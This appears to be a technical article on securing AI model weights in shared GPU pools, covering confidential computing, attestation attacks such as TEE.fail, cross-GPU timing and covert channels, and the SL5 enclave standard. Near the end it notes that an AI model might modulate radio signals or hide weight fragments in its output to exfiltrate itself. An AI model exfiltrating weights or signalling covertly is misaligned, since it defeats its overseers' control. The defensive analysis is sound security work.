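*Trusted Heterogeneous Disaggregated Architectures* (2023), a set of research slides, listed the security of disaggregated systems as a research gap. Parts of that gap have since narrowed, but the evidence is stronger for some of the conditions a pool must meet than for others.

| Condition | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Each accelerator works for one host at a time | Shown in normal operation by DxPU, but not under attack |
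| The switches block every path between tenants | Vendor claim: Liqid promises separation between groups |
| Tenants cannot change the fabric manager's table | Chameleon restricts changes to its staff; not tested against an attacker |
| A separate component checks the table | Research prototype by Dhar and colleagues |
| Clearing removes all data | Partly shown, on an older GPU; only a power cycle cleared everything |
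| The accelerator's firmware is unaltered | Untested; HETEE assumes it |
| Nobody can read or forge traffic on the fabric | Not met by DxPU, which leaves encryption to future work |

A host with weights also needs a working IOMMU to restrict the accelerators that the pool attaches to it.

An operator can meet several of these conditions by policy, without waiting for new products. If the GPUs that hold weights stay with one host, in a pod that no tenant shares, the operator rarely has to clear them and never has to trust firmware that a tenant has controlled. The conditions are hardest to meet in a busy public pool that moves GPUs between bare-metal tenants several times a day. Each transfer there depends on the manager's table, the clearing and the firmware all being right, and published tests do not yet justify relying on those three to protect secret weights.

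## How encryption and attestation protect weights when the host or fabric is not trusted

The protections described so far depend on the honesty of whoever configures them. A dishonest operator, or an attacker who takes over the hypervisor or the fabric manager, can reconfigure these protections without having to break them. In the earlier example of a pool with four GPUs, someone who controlled the fabric manager could deliberately move GPU 2 to host B while the GPU still held 70 GB of weights.

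Confidential computing is designed for a hostile host and fabric. Both carry the data, but encryption prevents them from reading it. Attestation, which is signed evidence of a machine's hardware and the software it is running, lets the model owner check the machine before trusting it with a key. The host can still stop the work at any time. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an MLSys 2026 study of NVIDIA's design, notes that confidential computing does not protect availability.

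### Loading weights into a confidential GPU

NVIDIA's design, which first appeared in the H100's generation, Hopper, also needs a processor that can run confidential virtual machines. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the memory of each confidential virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The virtual machine controls the GPU by passthrough, and the weights reach the GPU as follows:

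1. The model owner uploads the weights in encrypted form. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and records a measurement, a short mathematical fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The GPU starts only firmware with a valid signature. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a shared secret through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.
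3. The GPU signs an attestation report with a key derived from a secret burned into the chip. The report has 64 records of measurements, covering firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.
4. The virtual machine sends its attestation evidence to the service that holds the weight key. The service releases the key only if the evidence matches the model owner's policy.
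5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again with one of the GPU's keys and places them in a staging buffer. This is unprotected host memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach.
6. The GPU fetches the data by DMA, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

A hostile hypervisor could give another tenant's network card access to the staging buffer, but the card would read only encrypted data. If the card changed a byte, the GPU's integrity check would fail. Replaying an old block would also fail, because both sides advance a counter with every message.

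Jain and colleagues note that confidential mode still leaves the weights unencrypted in GPU memory for speed, as in an ordinary deployment. A firewall inside the GPU therefore stops the host from reaching the protected region through the GPU's BARs and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned one 16 MB BAR on an H100 in confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. The other 1,042 locations returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA has not published what most registers do.

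In the pool example, the firewall would also stop host B from reading the protected region of GPU 2 while the GPU remained in confidential mode. Leaving that mode requires a reset. Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents that the GPU can delete its keys and wipe its memory before that memory becomes visible on PCIe. If the GPU follows that sequence, its memory will be empty when host B gains access to it.

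Attestation identifies the software but does not show that the software is safe. A model server that copied its weights to an unencrypted drive could still produce a valid attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore recommends that the model owner also audit the path the weights take through the approved software.

### Replacing the staging buffer with SPDM, IDE and TDISP

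The staging buffer adds work to every transfer. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, in *ACAI*, count three copies of the data and two rounds of encryption or decryption in software for each transaction. A device that could reach the virtual machine's private memory directly would need one copy and no encryption in software. Three standards together make this possible:

- SPDM lets the processor's side check the device's identity and firmware, and agree on keys with it.
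- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe packets in hardware and detects changes to them.
- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device joins and leaves a particular confidential virtual machine.

IDE is not enough without the other two. Sridhara and colleagues point out that a hypervisor with access to the IDE keys could decrypt the traffic, because the designers of IDE did not assume a hostile hypervisor. In newer designs from Intel and AMD, a trusted component on the processor side, the TEE Security Manager, handles secure communication with the device instead.

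When the host assigns a GPU to a confidential virtual machine, the security manager verifies the GPU and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the GPU can use DMA on the virtual machine's private memory, though the IOMMU still checks each request. In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the TDX software manages the mappings to private memory, so the hypervisor cannot redirect another device there. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, keeps a secure table of devices for the same purpose.

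Direct access through TDISP also makes the GPU part of the virtual machine's trusted computing base. Faulty GPU firmware may then be able to read the virtual machine's private memory, whereas a staging buffer limits it to what the virtual machine places in the buffer.

### Current hardware support

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode is available on the H100 and H200 and on the Blackwell B100 and B200, and also lists the upcoming Vera Rubin generation. On CPUs, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are both in production.

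The direct path is less mature. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers plan to add the rest later. Gu and colleagues cite release notes showing that Hopper and Blackwell still use the staging buffer with NVIDIA's driver version 590. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found the same on B200s with a later driver. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that the GPUs in a Blackwell server use TDISP.

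Support for several GPUs has also arrived in stages. NVIDIA's early software let a confidential virtual machine use only one H100. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several but encrypts only PCIe traffic. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for performance reasons, according to a company presentation that Gu and colleagues cite. Jain and colleagues write that NVLink traffic is encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, but the presentation is the better source. NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, but it also carries weights if the software copies them between GPUs.

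Blackwell adds NVLink encryption, so a B200 server can protect a model split over eight GPUs. A model spread over several servers also needs protection on the network. Asad and Grunseid describe transfers between servers, including RDMA, as harder under confidential computing but did not measure them.

### What Gu and colleagues found in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA has published little about how its confidential mode works. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls to an encryption library and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine had AMD processors and eight H100s, but they could use only one GPU at a time in confidential mode. They identified six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU and looked for anything a hostile host could still see or change.

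| Data path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Encrypted contents, but readable and changeable queue information |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted data, but timing that may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted reports, but a visible pointer that moves after each fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Some unprotected command queues and completion signals |
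| Commands to clear memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA, which carries the weights | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software is closed-source |

The queue information could let a hostile host track the driver's commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop them. The completion signals matter most when memory is reassigned, because a forged signal might cause the driver to treat memory as cleared before the GPU had finished clearing it. Gu and colleagues did not turn either weakness into an attack that recovered weights, but they concluded in their conference slides that the design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information as well.

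CUDA moves the weights, so its path matters most here, but it is also the one the researchers were least certain about. They could only infer how CUDA protects the weights by looking at the keys it requests. Asad and Grunseid provide some of the missing evidence. They recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a B200 to the virtual machine, so the software was apparently decrypting all of it. They did not check transfers in the other direction or try to attack the system.

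### The effect on speed

Asad and Grunseid compared confidential and ordinary runs on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in showing low overhead, but they also report the settings that perform badly.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, modified software | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
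| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, short answers | 14.4% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Most of the avoidable loss comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. In a test with the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B, the server sent about 185 pieces of work for each step of text generation. This added

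185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that normally took 4.5. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole sequence of operations and sending it to the GPU as a single unit. In a synthetic test, recording the full sequence reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

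The loss with Qwen3-8B had a related cause. The standard software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. The modified software moves the copying to a separate worker, so the GPU can continue.

NVLink encryption causes most of the remaining loss when a model uses several GPUs. It reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11 to 18%, and small writes took about four times as long. The paper reports a loss of about 10% for group operations, although the bandwidths it lists imply 13 to 16%. The MiniMax model ran on four GPUs at 94% of its eight-GPU speed, so using fewer GPUs can reduce both the overhead and hardware costs.

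Loading the model slows down much more. Only about one processor core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, which limited transfers to roughly 10 GB per second in one test. In a second set of results, transfers ran at 3.5 GB per second with confidential mode and 51.6 without it. Loading the 140 GB model onto a B200, which has enough memory to hold it, would therefore take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about 3. This hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it would matter in a pool that reassigns GPUs several times a day. The measurements exclude attestation time.

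Jain and colleagues cite a latency overhead of 10 to 20% as a reason most model serving still runs without confidential computing. Newer results suggest that well-tuned software can make the overhead much lower, at least within one server. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) still lists the overhead for large language models as an open research problem. An operator should measure its own workload before rejecting confidential mode as too slow.

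### Flaws in PCIe link encryption

In 2025, four Intel employees found three flaws in the IDE specification (The Hacker News, 2025). A missing check may let an attacker reorder packets. In the other two, a device doesn't fully clear old traffic after a request times out or a connection changes, so it may accept outdated or incorrect data. To exploit these flaws, an attacker must be able to create particular traffic patterns at the PCIe interface, according to CERT/CC.

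These flaws mainly threaten data integrity. They might cause a GPU to use an outdated block of weights, but the published descriptions do not suggest that an attacker could use them to copy a model. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives the packet-reordering flaw a low severity rating of 1.8 out of 10. PCI-SIG, the organization that maintains PCIe, has drafted a change to the specification. NVIDIA's current GPUs encrypt their data in software and use the staging buffer, so the flaws matter more for the direct connections that will replace that buffer.

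### Physical attacks and stolen attestation keys

TEE.fail, which researchers disclosed in October 2025, is a more serious attack because it undermines attestation itself. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current server standard, and recorded the traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News. They used it to extract keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the secret keys that sign attestation evidence on fully updated machines.

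A dishonest operator with a stolen signing key can make an ordinary virtual machine look confidential. The model owner's service finds a valid signature on the attestation evidence and releases the weight key to a machine whose memory the operator can read. Researchers showed that they could defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode this way, without opening the GPU. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they also forged Intel evidence that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were meaningless.

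A fix is unlikely on existing processors. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. The forum post attributes the same position to Intel and adds that updated processor code cannot repair the memory encryption. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also describes confidential computing as a defense against attackers who use software.

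TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so it adds little risk from ordinary co-tenants. The danger is much greater if the operator's own staff may be hostile, or if a key service accepts attestation evidence from any genuine processor. In the second case, an attacker could use an attestation key stolen from a server in one building to unlock weights meant for another. A model owner can reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from listed machines in a data center with trusted physical security.

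Better hardware might eventually reduce the need for that trust. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells AI security services.

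### Dependence on the processor

NVIDIA's design also fails if an attacker uses software to break into the confidential virtual machine, because that machine decrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, holds the GPU's keys and fully controls its settings. Gu and colleagues list twelve published studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, and note that these flaws require prompt updates to firmware and processor code. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) reports that most research designs for confidential GPUs similarly rely on the processor to protect the GPU driver.

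Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the weight key. The key service checks the accelerator's own attestation evidence, and the processor just forwards encrypted data that it cannot read, so a flaw in the processor's protection would not reveal the weights.

*Ascend-CC* (2024) applies this idea to a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator built specifically for AI. It treats the host processor as a possible attacker, so it does not need a confidential virtual machine. Its developers added protected memory and encryption functions to a Huawei Ascend 910A, ran generative AI models on it, and consider the performance practical. The design shows that an accelerator can protect weights from its own host, but one research system on one older chip is little evidence of whether GPU manufacturers will offer the same protection. HETEE, the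 isolated pool from the previous section, also avoids trusting the host processor, but uses a separate controller.

ACAI still depends on the processor but extends the processor's protection to more kinds of accelerators. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which labels each small block of memory with the class of software allowed to use it. The hardware checks these labels whenever a processor core or device accesses memory. The labels separate confidential virtual machines from the hypervisor, but they do not identify which confidential virtual machine owns a device. The hypervisor also programs Arm's IOMMU, so it could give one tenant's GPU access to another tenant's memory.

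Sridhara and colleagues closed this gap by giving each accelerator a verified identity and a single owner. Trusted software keeps the IOMMU's mappings identical to those of the virtual machine that owns the device, and no two accelerators can map the same protected memory. A hostile hypervisor can no longer redirect a device without detection. The prototype worked with a GPU and with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure.

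On average, ACAI took 43.5% longer than unprotected execution for the GPU and 12.1% longer for the FPGA. These figures are estimates made with a simulator and an older Arm board, because no processor with CCA was available. ACAI relies on the accelerator to encrypt its side of the link and protect its own memory, so it cannot make an ordinary GPU confidential by itself.

### Scattering the weights with CloakLM

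Even in confidential mode, anyone who gets past the GPU's access controls can read the weights. It is still unknown whether GPUBreach works against a GPU in that mode. CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, tries to make stolen memory less useful. It assumes that an attacker can copy raw bytes from the GPU or the PCIe link but cannot see the software's record of where each piece of the model belongs. The attacker might be a co-tenant on another host, a GPU on the same fabric or a person with a device on the PCIe link.

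CloakLM protects weights in three ways. It shapes PCIe traffic so that an attacker has less spare bandwidth for copying data. It shuffles the weights within and between the model's layers, which hides the order in which the model uses them. It also scatters the weights over different physical pages of GPU memory. The model server still reads its data in the normal order because the GPU's page tables translate the addresses.

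The system needs no special hardware and works with PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used packages for running models. Jain and colleagues tested it with LLaMA and Qwen models on several GPUs and report that the models ran at nearly normal speed. Its low overhead makes it attractive for older GPUs without a confidential mode.

But CloakLM does not protect weights from a hostile host, because it trusts the server's operating system, hypervisor and firmware. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and concede that an attacker who can read the page tables could defeat CloakLM. GPUBreach gained access to those tables.

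Scattering is also weaker than encryption against an attacker who has only the raw bytes. Properly encrypted data reveals almost nothing without the key. With CloakLM, the attacker already has every weight and only has to find the right order. If the 140 GB model were stored in 2 MB pages, the attacker would have 70,000 readable pieces. Trying every order would be infeasible, but the pieces contain clues, such as the layer statistics that identified model families in the GPUBreach experiments. If the secret model was a modified version of a public one, an attacker might match many pieces to their positions in the public version.

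It is unclear how much work this would take, but the effort may deter an attacker with a damaged or partial copy. An attacker who had copied all the memory could work on the copy offline for months, long after the operator had fixed the weakness that allowed the theft.

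## What shared hosts still leak through timing, and when dedicated machines are required

Encryption hides what a tenant stores in memory, but not how busy the memory is. Two tenants on one server often share parts that can handle only so many requests at once, so each slows the other down. A tenant that repeatedly times reads of its own memory can therefore learn when a neighbor is active. The IOMMU and the page tables cannot block this timing channel, because the attacker reads only memory it has permission to read.

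In a timing side channel, the victim accidentally reveals information while doing its normal work. In a covert timing channel, a sender deliberately creates delays that a receiver decodes as a message. The sender could be a malicious library inside a model server that can read the weights but has no network connection to send them over.

### Two GPUs and one memory controller

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a timing channel between GPUs with no direct connection to each other. The researchers did much of the work on a workstation with one Intel processor and two NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada cards. Each card had its own root port and IOMMU, and no NVLink connected them. But the DMA traffic from both cards went through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to host memory.

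The attacker runs a program on one GPU without administrator rights. The program reserves a buffer in host memory, reads it repeatedly, and times the reads with the GPU's clock. When the other GPU writes to host memory, the attacker's reads can take longer.

The delay depends more on how much memory the victim touches than on how fast it writes. In one test, the victim wrote 4 GB per second either to a small region that it kept reusing or to a large one. The attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer with the large region. This is probably because the IOTLB can hold the translations for the small region but not the large one. With the large region, the IOMMU has to keep reading its page tables from host memory, which gives the memory controller more work.

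Song and colleagues tested this explanation by turning the IOMMU off and on again. The victim's activity added 70 to 79 nanoseconds to the attacker's reads while the IOMMU was on, but this delay disappeared when it was off and returned when it was back on. The signal therefore seems to come from the hardware that keeps the two GPUs out of each other's memory, so turning it off would be a poor defense.

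Turning off the IOMMU also changes other things, such as the addresses the devices use, so the experiment does not prove the explanation. The researchers could not repeat the test on their other two machines because they did not administer them.

The researchers located the shared component more precisely on a server with two processors and separate memory controllers. A victim using the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to a normal read time of 845 nanoseconds, while one using the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. The channel also worked between containers and between user accounts, but the researchers did not test it between virtual machines.

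### Answer lengths and refusals

The victims in the main experiments were language models that used CPU offloading, which keeps part of a model's data in host memory and helps when the model doesn't fit on the GPU. While such a model generates an answer, its GPU keeps writing intermediate results to host memory, so a longer answer disturbs the attacker's reads for longer.

The researchers learned the relationship between delay and answer length from one run of the model and tested it on a new run. When they could tell the requests apart, the estimated lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The result held for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. These tests used answers of fixed lengths. When one model ended its answers without a fixed length, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

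In three of nine new runs across the three larger models, the attack failed because the attacker could not separate the requests, and so could not estimate anything. Requests had to be about two seconds apart, and the method could not separate two answers that the model was generating at the same time. A busy commercial server handles many requests at once, so an outsider using this version of the attack would learn little about any one of them. The attack also needed the host's memory to be under load, which an attacker can create but an operator might notice. The timing program itself did not measurably slow the victim.

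The same delays sometimes revealed whether the model had refused a request, because many models refuse in a sentence or two. On the smallest model, the attacker's accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a 14-billion-weight model from the same family, it was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The attack didn't work on Mistral-7B, which refused only 2 of 22 prompts that should have led to refusals.

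Loading weights from host memory into the GPU barely affected the attacker's read times. In one model, about 8 GB of weights per second moved into the GPU, and only about 1 GB of intermediate results per second moved back to host memory. The researchers attribute the delays the attacker measured to the smaller flow, because reads by the victim's GPU caused almost no delay in separate tests. The attacker could therefore learn how long the model was working but almost nothing about its weights.

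### A production server that did not leak

Song and colleagues also attacked a more typical production setup, the vLLM model server with LMCache, which moves some intermediate results to host memory. They tried four configurations, including one with 48 simultaneous requests and peak writes of 8.47 GB per second. In all four, the attacker did no better than chance at detecting whether the model was active.

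The probable reason is that LMCache writes in short bursts with long pauses between them. A different server, SGLang, kept part of the weights in host memory and wrote about 6 GB per second almost continuously, and the attacker recovered its answer lengths with a correlation of 0.996. However, SGLang ran on a different machine, so the bursts alone may not explain the difference. A model whose weights and intermediate results all fit in GPU memory would probably leak even less, because it would write little to host memory.

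### Two defenses against the memory channel

The more reliable defense is to give tenants who distrust each other separate memory controllers. This almost eliminated the delay in the two-processor test. But a server like that one can then host only two such groups of tenants, and the operator has to know which slots and memory belong to each controller.

The other defense is to make the victim touch the same amount of memory whatever it is doing. In a test where the attacker had to distinguish a small memory region from a large one, the victim padded its writes to cover 256 megabytes. Even after retraining on the padded traffic, the attacker's accuracy fell from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the padding would slow a real model server. To hide an answer's length, the padding would also have to continue after the answer ended, which they did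 not test.

### Timing channels through other shared parts

A tenant moved to another memory controller still shares other components with its neighbors. Tiemann and colleagues used one of these, the IOTLB, for a timing attack. Their attacker controlled an FPGA card, which some clouds rent out with full access. The card filled part of the IOTLB with its own address translations, waited, and then requested the same addresses again. A slow reply meant the neighboring device had pushed out one of the translations.

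Tiemann and colleagues used this method to record traces from a network card and from an NVIDIA Tesla T4 running a database. They also built two covert channels. The attack is more precise than timing a shared memory controller because it shows which part of the IOTLB the neighbor used. But the attacker needs a device behind the same IOMMU and close control over that device's memory requests. Tiemann and colleagues expected faster links such as PCIe 5.0 and CXL to make finer-grained attacks practical.

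Three other studies used the links between devices. *Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) measured congestion in a PCIe switch. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) and *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) used the direct links between NVIDIA GPUs. The table follows the comparison by Song and colleagues.

| Study | What the attacker and victim share | What creates the signal |
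|---|---|---|
| IOTLB-SC | The IOMMU's translation cache | One device pushes out another's translations |
| Invisible Probe | A PCIe switch | Congestion in the switch |
| Spy in the GPU-box | Direct links between GPUs | Competition for a GPU's cache |
| NVBleed | NVLink | Competition for the link |
| Song and colleagues | A host memory controller | Competition for host memory |

An operator could prevent the first four by choosing slots carefully and leaving out NVLink. The workstation used by Song and colleagues met those conditions but still leaked. An operator needs detailed knowledge of a shared server's layout to avoid every known channel, and researchers may later find another shared component that leaks.

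### How much fits through 20 bits per second

Song and colleagues also built a covert channel. The sending program wrote to a large region of host memory to signal a 1 and paused to signal a 0. At 20 bits per second, the receiver decoded a random 512-bit message without error. Later tests at that speed had error rates of 1 to 2%. At 100 bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9%, because the receiver could take only about three measurements per bit.

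An encryption key often has 256 bits, so sending one would take

256 ÷ 20 = 12.8 seconds.

The 140 GB model contains 1.12 trillion bits. Sending it would take

1,120,000,000,000 ÷ 20 = 56 billion seconds,

or about 1,800 years. Even at 50 bits per second, the fastest rate the researchers considered reliable, it would take about 700 years.

An attacker who has already copied the encrypted model file needs only the key to read it. The operator may not have guarded the file closely on its storage server because it was unreadable. A malicious program inside the model server could send the attacker the key in 13 seconds. The program must be able to reach the key, so a key that never leaves protected hardware is much safer than one in ordinary memory.

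The evidence is much stronger for some secrets than for others:

| Secret | What timing attacks have achieved |
|---|---|
| Activity | Between separate GPUs, an attacker can detect when some models are working and estimate the length of their answers |
| Model structure | Earlier work recovered information about a model's layers from a program on the same GPU |
| Encryption keys | Earlier work recovered a key by timing memory on one GPU; between GPUs, a cooperating sender could transmit one |
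| Weights | None of the studies described here copied a large model's weights |

Weights are hard to read through timing because a GPU does nearly the same work whatever their values. An attacker can learn from timing that a layer is large without learning the values in it. Timing channels are therefore a good reason to keep untrusted programs away from private conversations and keys, but a co-tenant is unlikely to copy 140 GB of weights through them. Direct reads are a stronger reason to use dedicated machines, because GPUBreach or a misconfigured switch can let a co-tenant copy a model in seconds or minutes.

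### RAND's five security levels

On a dedicated server, no other tenant shares the GPU, PCIe switch or memory controller, but attacks can still come through the shared network, the operator's staff or the hardware suppliers. How much further a company should go depends on who is likely to attack it.

The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. Each of its five levels describes a system that could probably stop a particular kind of attacker:

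| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND focuses on the weights because they embody a company's investment in data and computing. It argued in its report that sufficient security would require far more investment than companies were then on course to make.

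*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker assumed at Level 5 to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. Such an attacker could bribe an employee, tamper with chips during manufacture or record the radio signals that computers give off. An operator worried only about other tenants would not need to plan for most of these attacks.

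### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-center operators and government specialists. It covers the measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It isn't a law, and the people acknowledged in it, including security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

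The standard puts everything that can reach protected weights into a weight enclave, an isolated part of a larger network. That larger network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. An enclave may run only software the company has tested, approved and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it.

These rules effectively exclude co-tenants, including the company's own AI agents. A model can propose an experiment from inside the enclave, but its code has to run in a confined environment elsewhere in the network, which prevents agents from running untested code beside the weights. The draft doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

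The standard also requires encryption on all links between accelerators, including NVLink, which rules out NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. Each enclave must be in one building and have no direct network link to another enclave, so staff have to carry large models between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

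No accelerator that companies can buy today meets all the requirements. The accelerator itself must block the host from reading protected memory by DMA, and host software must not be able to override this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, this protection depends partly on the host's processor. The accelerator must also check the signature on all code it runs, prove its identity to other accelerators and resist physical tampering.

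Signatures alone would not be enough, because a hostile host might run approved operations in an order that copies the weights out. The standard suggests that the accelerator could accept only approved sequences, as in the Ascend-CC research design. Another option is to combine operations into larger programs that the company has checked for leaks. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either method will work for all the tasks an enclave must run.

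### Working out an outbound limit for 140 GB

An enclave still has to send out the model's answers, and an attacker inside could hide pieces of the weights in them. The standard therefore calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave per second. This limit works even when nobody notices the theft, but only if the model is much larger than the output its users need.

The standard does not set a number. For a 140 GB model, the operator can divide the size by the shortest acceptable time for a theft:

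| Shortest time to copy 140 GB | Outbound limit |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 54 KB per second |
| 1 year | 4.4 KB per second |
| 10 years | 0.44 KB per second |

The one-year limit of 4.4 KB per second allows only about 1,100 tokens per second for the whole enclave, assuming a token takes up about 4 bytes of text. The Qwen3.5-9B server in the earlier confidential computing tests exceeded that, producing 1,772 tokens per second without encryption, or about 7 KB per second. An attacker who could replace all of that output with weights would copy 140 GB in less than eight months.

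Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning and summarizing results before they leave. Very large models are easier to protect. Under the same one-year rule, a 1,000 GB model could send about 32 KB per second.

The theft may also be easier than the calculation suggests. An attacker who stored each weight in half a byte instead of 2 bytes would need only 35 GB, although the copied model might perform slightly worse. At 4.4 KB per second, that would take three months. If the attacker controlled ten enclaves holding the same model, each could send a different part, and the theft would take nine days. The operator should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful copy and on the combined output of every enclave that holds the model.

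An outbound limit gives a key almost no protection, since 32 bytes would pass through in less than a hundredth of a second. The standard separately requires accelerators to store keys in hardware that the host cannot read. The limit also cannot stop distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's legitimate answers.

The 20-bit-per-second timing channel would add only 2.5 bytes per second to the 4.4 KB. An operator who has set a sensible outbound limit can ignore that channel when estimating how long it would take to steal the weights. The standard puts more emphasis on radio signals, which an AI model might deliberately change to send a message, and requires shielded racks for systems that process protected weights.

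### RAND's data center design and NIST's draft

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a facility that runs trained models but does not train them, which allows fixed software and simpler hardware. The design divides the facility into strict partitions connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A diode that lets questions into a partition cannot carry weights out, but it cannot carry answers out either, so answers need a separate, controlled exit. The design also uses formal methods, mathematical proofs that a component follows its specification.

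RAND argues that operators could build such a facility now with proven technology. It recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its claim rests on the available technology rather than on a working facility. The SL5 standard, however, requires some hardware features that current accelerators lack.

The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson addresses AI data centers in general and accepts that many will have several tenants. It lists side channels, competition for resources and deliberate attacks on power or cooling among the risks of sharing. It mainly recommends continuous identity checks for every user and program, close monitoring, hardware that verifies software at startup, and confidential computing. It also suggests human approval for critical actions, such as deploying a new model.

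| | SL5 standard | RAND's design | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Only approved, signed software near the weights | Strict partitions in a purpose-built facility | Several tenants, with monitoring and identity checks |
| Interconnects | Encrypted links between accelerators and limited outbound data | One-way links and formally verified protocols | Optional rate limits at the gateways of high-security sites |
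| Accelerators and other hardware | Memory protection that the host cannot override | Minimal, purpose-built features | Hardware that verifies software, and confidential computing |

NIST's draft does not specify when an operator should stop sharing a server, so an operator could follow all its recommendations and still put an untrusted tenant on the same memory controller as a secret model. The draft does not rank tenants by risk or set a limit on outbound data, and it leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to other work. NIST intends it as a foundation for later guidelines, which could be more specific.

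### The cost of dedicated machines

The most immediate drawback of a dedicated server is idle hardware. The 140 GB model needs two 80 GB GPUs, but many servers have eight. If nothing else may run on the server, 75% of its GPUs sit idle. The owner can reduce the waste by running four copies of the model, if there are enough requests, or by adding its own approved programs. A small company with one lightly used model can do neither, so it could pay four times as much for a dedicated server as for the two GPUs it needs.

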